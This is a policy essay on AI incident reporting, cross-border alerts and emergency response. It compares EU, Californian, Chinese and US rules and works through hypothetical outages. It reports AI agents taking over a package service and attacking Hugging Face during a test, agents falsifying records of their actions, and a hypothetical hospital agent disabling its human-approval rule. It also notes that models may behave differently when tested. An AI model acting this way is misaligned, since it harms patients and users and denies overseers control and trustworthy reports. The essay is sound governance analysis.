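The vocabulary for AI incidents comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that includes the United States but not China. Its 2024 definition of an AI incident covers events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms people, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or damages property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". A day-long blackout caused by an AI system would be an incident under this definition, but the EU AI Act counts a disruption only if it is irreversible.

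In 2025 the OECD introduced a common reporting framework, a list of 29 items that a report can contain, so that officials can compare AI incidents across countries. The framework does not oblige anyone to write a report or send it abroad. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary by the think tank The Future Society of a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, recommends that international bodies publish guidance on using the framework.

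The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, 2026, comes closest to an international alert system. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new endorsements, which probably explains the additions but not the omission. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions.

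The signatories say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the detailed wording is much weaker. They "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and warning signs of serious harm, and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration contains no contact points, deadlines, thresholds or procedures for a government that receives an alert. Developers make the firmest promise, committing to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That would cover a test like the one at OpenAI in July, but the commitment is political and carries no penalty.

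Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further. He urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and greater openness about serious incidents and near misses, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, which are mainly preventive (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council to build on the UN's existing scientific panel and its dialogue open to every country, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). No state has to act on his call. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's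 *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so his successor will have to pursue it.

The United States and China have discussed a hotline. Before President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that the White House was exploring an emergency channel for AI (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026)). China announced a more modest outcome, an agreement to hold a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). No dedicated line appears to have opened by early December.

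*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that the channels officials would have to rely on, which are the Beijing–Washington hotline, a defence telephone link and embassy contacts, fall short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. If stolen model weights were spreading or an AI system were attacking infrastructure in several countries, an American official would need to reach a Chinese counterpart who understood the technology. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want US-China dialogue on AI to remain a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls. A hotline is compatible with that approach because the two governments can agree to use one without resolving their other disagreements.

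### One outage in three countries

Suppose a Californian developer runs an AI agent on rented servers in Canada, and a mobile-money company in Sierra Leone uses it to screen payments for fraud. After an update, the agent starts blocking most legitimate payments, and for three days shops and clinics cannot take money by phone. Nobody is known to have been hurt. Payment companies in other countries use the same agent.

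The table shows how AI rules and international arrangements in December 2026 would apply to the incident. Sierra Leonean law may require the payment company to inform its own regulator, but that duty would not extend to anyone abroad.

| What needs to happen | Who could do it | Is anyone obliged to? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the fault to the agent | The payment company and the developer | **No**, unless their contract requires it |
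| Tell the US authorities | The developer | **Probably not**: no death, injury or catastrophic damage for California's law, and federal guidance is voluntary |
| Tell Sierra Leone's government what failed | The developer or the US government | **No** |
| Tell Canada, where the agent runs | The developer | **No** |
| Warn other countries that use the agent | The developer or any informed government | **No** |
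| Decide whether to stop the agent everywhere | The developer, or the US government by stretching another law | **No** |
| Investigate and approve the restart | The developer | **No** |

Canada and Sierra Leone have both signed the Paris Call, but Canada would have nothing to share because nobody was required to tell Canada about the fault. If a loss of control caused a death, the developer would have to report it to California, but the state's law does not mention passing reports on to foreign governments.

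Sierra Leone's strongest power is to block the agent within its own borders. If the company still had an older screening system, this could restore payments within hours. Otherwise, the company would have to choose between stopping payments and processing them unscreened. Blocking the agent would not give officials access to the logs in Canada or help the next country. Participants at the Barbados summit called for stronger institutions to respond to AI risks, particularly in the Global South. Such institutions would help a government in this position ask the right questions, but the developer could still decline to answer.

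### When an incident needs an international response

A duty to inform other countries would need a threshold, since most AI failures do not concern foreign governments. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude the field, as it often does for military uses?
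3. Did the model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? Any of these means immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
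7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The answers lead to one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten cases, asking what evidence would have been available at different times. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. The results come from their own criteria, not from existing law.

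| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Claude for espionage against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users made sexualised images of real people with Grok | Escalate |
| An AI agent platform left about 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
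| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-made fake news | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

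The Grok case shows how the classification works. AI plainly contributed to the harm, no exclusion applied, and the incident was not a type that calls for immediate escalation. A single image might score only 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity. But at the peak, users were making about 6,700 images an hour with the same feature, so the images were grouped under the fourth criterion and scored 4 to 5 together. The result was "escalate" because of that score and the harm in many countries.

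The score is less certain than it appears. Gomez and colleagues also report that the case did not exceed level 3 in any category under the scale's written descriptions, which fit distress and loss of dignity poorly. It scored 3 in several categories, but the method has no rule for combining them, so an official who applied the scale literally might have declined to escalate. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors could reach different conclusions, and ten cases are too few to show how often that would happen.

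Their criticism of existing laws is more convincing. A developer can see its model help somebody work on a weapon, but it usually can't see what that person does next. If the law requires a report only after confirmed harm, the developer doesn't know whether it has to report. The World Health Organization's rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

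Gomez and colleagues find only one trigger that applies without confirmed harm, the deception clause in California's SB 53. They overlook the rule on stolen weights in the EU's Code of Practice, which applies even if nobody has used the weights. They also quote SB 53's whistleblower definition, which is broader than the one that governs companies' reports, so the law covers less than they suggest.

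The EU's law on computer failures in finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), offers more practical thresholds. They include more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, and effects in at least two member states. DORA also requires companies to combine failures with the same root cause. The mobile-money company in Sierra Leone could check figures like these within a day. People could dispute what counts as "serious harm", and California's threshold of $1 billion in property damage would exclude the outage.

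### Harms with no starting date

Some harms never become incidents because they have no clear starting date. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for their potential to disempower users, roughly by leading them to give up their own judgement. It found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000, but the proportion rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

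Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions". Reporting laws are written for events with a time, a cause and a victim, and most of these conversations would not qualify individually. Gomez and colleagues' own criteria don't solve the problem either, because the harm is always present in many countries, so an assessor would have to escalate it permanently or ignore it.

Because fraud never stops, banks compare losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI. They would require a report when a harm becomes unusually common, severe or concentrated in one group.

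Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and 70 in every 100,000 normally show signs of a mental health crisis each week. A regulator requires the developer to report if the rate stays more than 20 per cent above that baseline for two weeks. An update then makes the chatbot more flattering, and the rate rises to 90 in every 100,000. That is 29 per cent above the baseline, or 20,000 more people a week. If the rate stays there for two weeks, the developer must report it, even if nobody can prove that the update harmed a particular user.

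Companies would have to agree on categories of harm and measure them continuously before anyone could set a tolerance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures describe different things and come from occasional studies. People might also come to accept the baseline as normal, which in the example means 70,000 people in crisis every week. If the regulator recalculated the baseline each year, a slow increase might never trigger a report, but a fixed ceiling alongside the tolerance would catch it. Developers could still change the figures by changing how they detect a crisis, so an outsider would need to check the method.

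### Emergencies involving loss of control

A year before the attack on Hugging Face, the research organisation RAND studied how governments and companies should prepare for an autonomous AI that human oversight no longer constrains. Its report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), divides the problem into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation.

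Detection is harder without agreement on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs matter most. It also depends heavily on developers' own tests, and models may behave differently when tested. Somani and colleagues recommend agreeing on a definition of loss of control with criteria for detecting it, making benchmarks more reliable, and sharing information about who is using large amounts of computing power.

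They find no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They want developers to write and rehearse escalation protocols, and governments to consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and coordinate internationally. They consider ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, essential for containment but possibly insufficient. Containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, so they recommend fast, flexible measures, further research and better protection for model weights.

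OpenAI's missed warnings before the July attack supported the finding on escalation. US guidance has since defined a control incident, but not when one becomes an emergency for other governments. Somani and colleagues do not settle this either, because they assign international coordination jointly to developers, safety institutes and government departments without saying which should decide.

### Models from other fields

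Governments often improvise institutions after a crisis, but Chatham House finds that the fastest responses use institutions that already exist. In 2008, central banks and finance ministries could lend to failing banks or guarantee their debts because they had the money, staff and legal powers. It also helped that every major economy was suffering at once and that officials understood how the damage was spreading.

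An AI emergency may have none of these advantages. The July attack hit one company, which did not know for about a week whose agents were responsible. The institutes that test AI models generally have no power to give orders, and no lender can rescue a company from an agent that has escaped. Automatic triggers are one useful precedent from finance. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too far, and The Future Society recommends similar "circuit breakers" for AI systems. But an exchange can halt trading because trades pass through its own systems, whereas an AI model may run in several countries under different operators. The 2008 reforms also gave poorer countries little say, and a group of AI-producing states could easily repeat that mistake.

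Computer security relies more on informal contacts. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It stopped spreading when an independent researcher bought a web domain. Experts shared information quickly, but some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. Chatham House finds that the attack led to reforms in Britain but hardly any international ones, since no institution had jurisdiction. The COVID-19 pandemic did have an international institution to respond to it, the WHO, but it could not enforce its advice, and governments argued over the origin of the disease. A similar argument could follow an AI attack launched from American servers without the US government's knowledge, and that risk is the best reason for a hotline.

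Aviation offers the closest precedent for the three-country case. Under an annex to the international civil aviation treaty, the country where an accident happens notifies the others concerned and leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the airline's home country, can each send a representative. Investigators look for causes rather than blame, and they also examine near misses. Under a similar rule for AI, Sierra Leone would lead the investigation of the payments outage, and the United States and Canada could take part.

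The evidence would be harder to obtain, however, because an AI developer's logs may be on another continent, while wreckage usually lies in the country that investigates the crash. The logs may also be less reliable than a flight recorder's data, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of what they had done. An AI failure can happen in dozens of countries at once, so the rule would have to specify which country leads the investigation. An investigation also does not contain the damage. In aviation, a separate authority can ground the aircraft, but most countries have no equivalent for AI.

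Humanitarian agencies have divided up urgent work since 2005 through the UN's cluster system, which gives each field, such as health, shelter or logistics, a lead agency that coordinates the others and tries to fill gaps when nobody else can. Governments could similarly agree in advance who would analyse a faulty model, contact its developer and help affected hospitals or payment systems keep going. This would be most useful to countries without their own AI specialists. But unlike an aid agency, which can bring its own tents and medicine, an AI response team would depend on the company that controls the model, or on a government with power over that company, to stop it.

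Chatham House proposes starting with rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes, which already test models together. The Future Society warns that companies could stop giving the institutes voluntary access if the institutes take on enforcement duties. The teams should therefore diagnose the fault and advise, while national authorities give the orders.

Chatham House also recommends negotiating agreements before a crisis. It cites a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which governments could adopt relatively quickly because a draft had existed for years. For AI, a short agreement would be enough at first. It would have each country name a contact available at all hours, require the developer's home government to pass on warnings, and give the country suffering the harm a right to the relevant logs. The Future Society's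 experts disagreed about how far countries could harmonise their rules, but these duties could apply under different national laws. The United States would have to take part because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based there, but it has not signed even the Paris Call.

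## How response provisions compare with prevention provisions

The main AI regimes have similar provisions for the period before release, asking developers to assess the risks, test the system and write down the results. Their provisions for responding to incidents differ more. Depending on the regime, a first report may be due within an hour, within fifteen days or not at all, and only some authorities can order a stop.

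The table covers the instruments in force in December 2026. Laws taking effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027 use essentially California's definition of a reportable incident but allow 72 hours to report, as Fischer and Presta note. Britain could probably use its general emergency power to stop an AI system, but that power includes no duty to report AI incidents.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models | California | US federal guidance | China |
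|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Law, but binds few providers, if any, before December 2027 | Law, plus a voluntary code | Law | Voluntary | Binding rules, plus a national plan |
| **Reportable event** | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible infrastructure disruption; infringement of rights | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Stolen weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; some deception | Control incidents and near misses | Cybersecurity incidents of the second-lowest grade or above |
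| **Deadline** | 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | None | 1 to 4 hours |
| **Recipient** | National authority or AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | NIST, CISA and NSA | Cyberspace or cybersecurity agency, sometimes the police |
| **Power to suspend** | National authorities and AI Office | European Commission | None | None in the guidance; Commerce used export controls in June | Internet regulator and other officials |
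| **Coordination** | Alerts between EU countries, then EU-wide restrictions | AI Office consults member states | State office may forward reports | Developer contacts those affected | Lead body depends on the type of emergency |
| **Independent investigation** | No duty; authority can demand records | No duty; AI Office can examine the model | None | Advises working with outside auditors | Central inquiry after the gravest emergencies |
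| **Conditions for resumption** | New assessment after a substantial modification | Under the code, developer must judge the risks acceptable | None | Developer verifies containment first | No published test |
| **Main prevention duties** | Risk management, logging, human oversight, conformity assessment | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it | Publish and follow a safety framework | Limit agents' access, build shutdown controls, hold drills | Security assessment and algorithm filing for influential public services |

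Voluntary US guidance has the broadest definition, but the shortest deadlines are in Chinese rules written for hacking and outages.

The provisions in the resumption row are the weakest. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what a government would want to know after the Hugging Face attack, including when OpenAI planned to restart testing and with what safeguards. Even if the attack had been reportable in California, the state's four-item report would not have included those plans.

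### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose a large Californian developer sells hospitals an agent that manages staff computer accounts and is built on the developer's own frontier model. One Monday in January 2027, the agent finds that waiting for human approval is slowing it down. It disables the approval rule and closes thousands of accounts, which locks doctors and nurses out of patient records. That Friday, doctors link a patient's death to an allergy they could not look up.

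The table lists this as a separate case in each of Munich, Los Angeles, New York and Hangzhou. The Hangzhou case involves a Chinese developer, and the outage there is serious enough to be reportable. The Californian developer has signed the EU's code of practice.

| Time | What happens | Who must hear of it by then |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 (Monday, 8 a.m.) | Staff lose access and turn to paper | Nobody outside the hospitals |
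| Hour 1 | The hospitals cut off the agent and call the developer | **Hangzhou:** the cybersecurity agency and the police, if the network is critical infrastructure |
| Hour 4 | Technicians start restoring accounts | **Hangzhou:** otherwise, the provincial cyberspace agency |
| Hour 24 | Records are still unavailable | **Munich:** the cybersecurity authority, if cybersecurity law covers the hospital |
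| Hour 30 | Records return | Nobody new; the disruption was reversible, so the EU's two-day deadline does not apply |
| Hour 72 | The hospitals review the logs | **Munich:** the cybersecurity authority, in more detail |
| Hour 96 (Friday, 8 a.m.) | Doctors link the death to the outage and tell the developer | Nobody yet, but reporting periods start in both US states |
| Hour 120 | The developer investigates | **Los Angeles and New York:** police or another suitable authority, if the agent still endangers patients elsewhere |
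| Hour 121 | | **Munich:** the AI Office, if the lockout counts as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Day 7 | | **New York:** the state's new AI office |
| Day 14 | | **Munich:** the AI Office, because of the death |
| Day 19 | | **Los Angeles:** the Office of Emergency Services |

Neither US state's AI law requires a report during the first four days. Federal guidance would class the event as a control incident on Monday and recommend telling three agencies, but the developer could ignore that recommendation. If a nurse had remembered the allergy and nobody had been hurt, the developer would never have had to report to either state. Even the duty to report on Friday applies only if disabling an approval rule counts as loss of control.

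The EU's high-risk rules add no duties in the Munich case, because account maintenance is unlikely to count as a high-risk use and the main duties do not apply yet. If the agent had instead ranked emergency patients and the hospital had bought it in 2028, then on Monday the hospital would have had to suspend it and inform the authority without undue delay.

The hospitals can stop their own agents within the hour, and the developer can stop them everywhere. Officials have narrower powers. In Munich, the European Commission could order interim measures, but only if the developer appears to have broken the AI Act and the danger is urgent. Hangzhou's officials could suspend the service if the developer had broken the generative AI rules, but those rules may not cover a product sold only to hospitals. Neither US state's AI law lets anyone order a stop. The Commerce Department could again require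 a licence for foreign users, but that would not by its terms protect an American hospital. In all four cities, patients at the next hospital therefore depend mainly on what the developer decides on Monday.

### Grades for 24 countries

A report from a programme of the World Internet Conference, a China-based international body, provides the widest comparison of countries' readiness. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) used public sources to check 130 yes-or-no facts about each of 24 countries, such as whether an emergency plan covers AI. They grouped the facts into 22 indicators and rated each country on every indicator, in tiers from S (the highest) to D. They count S and A as "relatively stable arrangements" and give no overall scores or rankings.

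Six facts make up the indicator for emergency response: a plan that covers AI, coordination between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios, the handling of real incidents, reviews afterwards, and records of recovery. A country reaches tier A if it has:

- a plan;
- coordination, a review or a recovery record;
- an exercise or a real response since 2024.

A government that has never rehearsed an AI emergency can therefore still get an A.

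| Indicator | Mainly concerns | Countries in tiers S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and risk modelling | Prevention | Nearly half |
| Independent verification and compliance review | Prevention | More than 40% |
| Red teaming, system evaluation and audits | Prevention | Fewer than 40% |
| Risk mitigation and deployment controls | Both | About one-fifth |
| Monitoring of risk signals | Both | About two-thirds |
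| Emergency response, coordination, recovery and review | Response | About 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Response | Fewer than 30% |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | Response | About one-quarter |

Countries are about as well prepared to handle an AI emergency as they are to test a model before release, but they do worse at collecting incident reports and warning one another.

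The very low grade for deployment controls partly reflects how rarely governments use their power to stop AI. To reach the top two tiers on that indicator, a country must have arrangements for suspending, withdrawing or taking over a system, and must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted one since 2024. The indicator is counted as prevention. If it were counted as response, prevention would have a clearer lead.

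The gap between written rules and practical capacity is larger. About two-thirds of the countries have stable arrangements for setting standards, and more than half have them for laws and policies. Standards, laws and policies are easier to produce than a tested shutdown procedure or a team that can examine a model.

The grades have several limitations. Qiao and colleagues recorded "no" wherever they found no evidence, so a government that keeps its preparations secret looks unprepared. They counted EU law for France, Germany and Italy, so a reporting duty that applies to hardly any providers may have improved those countries' grades. Only three of the 24 countries are in the lower income groups. Several AI companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and MiniMax, contributed to or commented on the report. The data end on August 31, before the US guidance on control incidents came out.

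### What the record of past incidents adds

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examines what happens in practice when AI systems fail. It covers 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2020 to 2026. The researchers searched published accounts of these incidents for signs of nine measures that EU law or US guidance expects after a system goes into use, including monitoring, reporting and withdrawal.

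Of 480 incidents, 77.1 per cent showed no evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires. Of those serious enough for the Act's reporting duty, 82.9 per cent showed no sign of a report. Yet 57.5 per cent of all the incidents involved some form of recall, suspension or removal, usually after the harm and under outside pressure. People outside the organisation, such as journalists, users and researchers, discovered 456 of the incidents.

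These figures do not measure lawbreaking, although Mumtaz and colleagues call missing evidence "non-compliance". The monitoring and reporting duties did not apply until August 2026, after the paper appeared, and companies rarely publish their monitoring records. Keyword searches can also mislead, because a search for words like "suspension" may pick up articles that merely call for one. Perez, using the same database, found that something stopped the system in only about one incident in five. Some of the difference is probably because Mumtaz and colleagues excluded malicious misuse and misinformation.

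One study found that 87.5 per cent of the 24 incidents that organisations discovered themselves fully or partly met the EU's monitoring standard, compared with 5.3 per cent of the rest. Much of this gap follows from the method, because the study judged whether monitoring existed partly by how the incident came to light. The database also misses failures that companies found and fixed quietly. Still, outsiders uncover nearly all the failures the public knows about, so a reporting system that accepts reports only from developers would lose its best source.

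### GovAI's seven recommendations

Several governments already had reporting rules in the summer of 2026, but the public learned of that season's attacks from independent researchers, government testers, hacked companies and developers that chose to speak. In its September brief GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, concludes that the rules in US states and the EU neither bring such incidents to light reliably nor ensure that anyone learns from them. It recommends that governments:

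1. require reports of near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its source;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports;
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

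The main objection to reporting near misses is that officials would receive more reports than they could handle. *Congress moves at tech pace* raises this objection to the FRONTIER Act, a bill under which three of the four reportable events require no harm and reports are due within 72 hours. No networked environment is perfectly secure, so a developer that tests agents constantly could owe reports constantly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an industry brief, calls for actionable information to reach the right people in time, and a large volume of unsorted alerts would not achieve that.

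Sorting reports by urgency answers most of this concern. Arnold and Llerena would reserve rapid reports for a small set of the most severe incidents and collect much of the rest periodically. OpenAI's discovery on July 5 that agents had taken over its package service belongs in the rapid group, because the agents had already broken a control and the company was about to restart the tests. A blocked attempt to open a forbidden web page could go into a quarterly summary. Wei and Heim also cover near misses in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, where they define incidents to include events that could have caused harm.

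The burden on developers is a weaker objection, at least to a short first report. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for the details only after the company has contained the problem. Preserving data is more burdensome. The July message board alone held over 70,000 messages and files, and logs from a commercial agent may contain customers' private information. A rule could require developers to keep all data for a short period and to preserve the relevant data after an incident.

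Covering internal tests can give companies a reason to assess risks less often. Arnold and Llerena warn that this happens when a duty to report arises only if a company assesses a risk, and nothing sets a minimum standard for assessments. GovAI's second recommendation therefore works only alongside a prevention provision that requires the tests.

Confidentiality is the most serious objection to independent investigations and shared lessons. Investigators may need to see model weights, unreleased research and unrepaired security flaws, and a leak could help attackers or competitors. Vetting investigators and delaying publication reduce the risk, and developers can share what failed without revealing how to exploit it. The AI Act already lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with non-EU countries under confidentiality agreements. The shortage of qualified investigators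 may be a harder problem to solve than confidentiality.

Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which spent a week not knowing whose agents had attacked it. But an escaped agent that uses stolen credentials may not carry its developer's label, and anyone running an open-weight model can remove the label. Tracing will work best for agents that stay within the rules, so victims still need a way to ask every major developer at once whether an agent is theirs.

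The objection to safe harbours is again that they weaken deterrence, which matters least if a pilot covers only near misses.

### Whether AI governance favours prevention

The usual claim is that AI governance puts prevention ahead of response. Whether it does depends on what one counts.

Prevention provisions outnumber response provisions, at least in laws and codes written for AI. One of the ten safety and security commitments in the EU's code deals with serious incidents. California requires developers' frameworks to cover ten subjects, and incident response is one. Perez found a binding requirement on halting a system in only seven of forty instruments. The US federal guidance is the exception, because eight of its ten practices cover detection and what follows.

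**Legal force** is less clear-cut. Prevention duties are numerous, but many let the company decide what they mean. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures it requires. Most vendors of high-risk systems in the EU will assess their own products. Response duties are fewer but often more exact, such as a fifteen-day deadline. China's rules are strict on both prevention and response, requiring an official assessment of some services before release and allowing their suspension afterwards.

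Institutional capacity is insufficient for both prevention and response. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed US framework based on mandatory government tests before release. A developer could release its model anyway if the government missed the deadline, so the tests would matter only if the government had enough staff to finish them on time. A power to suspend models is similarly weak if nobody in the agency can judge whether a model is dangerous. The country grades are consistent with this, since testing and emergency response score about the same.

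Prevention measures have been used far more than response powers written for AI, mainly because developers carry out prevention themselves. The largest companies test their models and publish results with each release. By early December, the European Commission had done no more than send information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Western authorities that stopped AI systems relied on export, privacy and vehicle laws instead.

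The claim is right about the texts and daily practice, but doubtful about legal force and capacity. More accurately, AI governance favours work a developer can do alone before release, and is much weaker on anything that requires an outsider with the authority to reject a model beforehand or stop it afterwards.

### The case for each

Some harms cannot be undone. Nobody can recall published model weights or a released pathogen, or reverse a fatal dose. Even a good emergency plan comes too late for such harms, so the money is better spent on preventing them through testing, security and decisions not to release a model.

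A simple calculation shows the limits of this reasoning. The expected loss from a possible failure is *hD*(1 − *r*), where *h* is the chance of the failure, *D* is the damage if nobody responds, and *r* is the share of that damage a response can avert. For example, a 2 per cent chance of a failure that would cost $1 billion gives an expected loss of $20 million if nobody responds.

| | Expected loss now | After halving *h* | After improving the response |
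|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital outage (*r* rises from 25% to 75%) | $15 million | $7.5 million | $5 million |
| Published dangerous weights (*r* rises from 0 to 10%) | $20 million | $10 million | $18 million |

Better response helps more with the outage, since most of the damage builds up over hours, while prevention matters more for the weights because almost nothing can be recovered. Qiao and colleagues similarly propose prompt containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and tests and thresholds before deployment for harms that are widespread and hard to reverse.

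One argument for more response capacity is that testing misses some failures. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety test, and the test gave them the opportunity. Evaluators cannot test an agent on every hospital network or in every combination with other software. Incident reports can fill some of these gaps. Hoefer points out that evaluators can use them to test for behaviour that has actually occurred, and standards bodies can use them to learn which precautions work.

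Response provisions also help legislators. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, though its narrow definition of an incident limits how much it produces. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would treat frontier AI, like nuclear power and aviation, as a "security-critical" sector with mandatory incident rules. It covers incidents after deployment, so it too could miss an attack that starts in a laboratory.

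Experts seem to regard response as cost-effective but not the top priority. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects. Incident response playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important. Sharing information about incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The group was small. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell security testing, though that interest would favour testing over playbooks.

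Prevention deserves the larger share of effort for models that could cause irreversible harm, especially before anyone publishes their weights. For agents already working in hospitals, banks and offices, additional spending probably does more good on response: a practised fallback, logs that investigators can trust, and an official who can order a stop before anyone has died.
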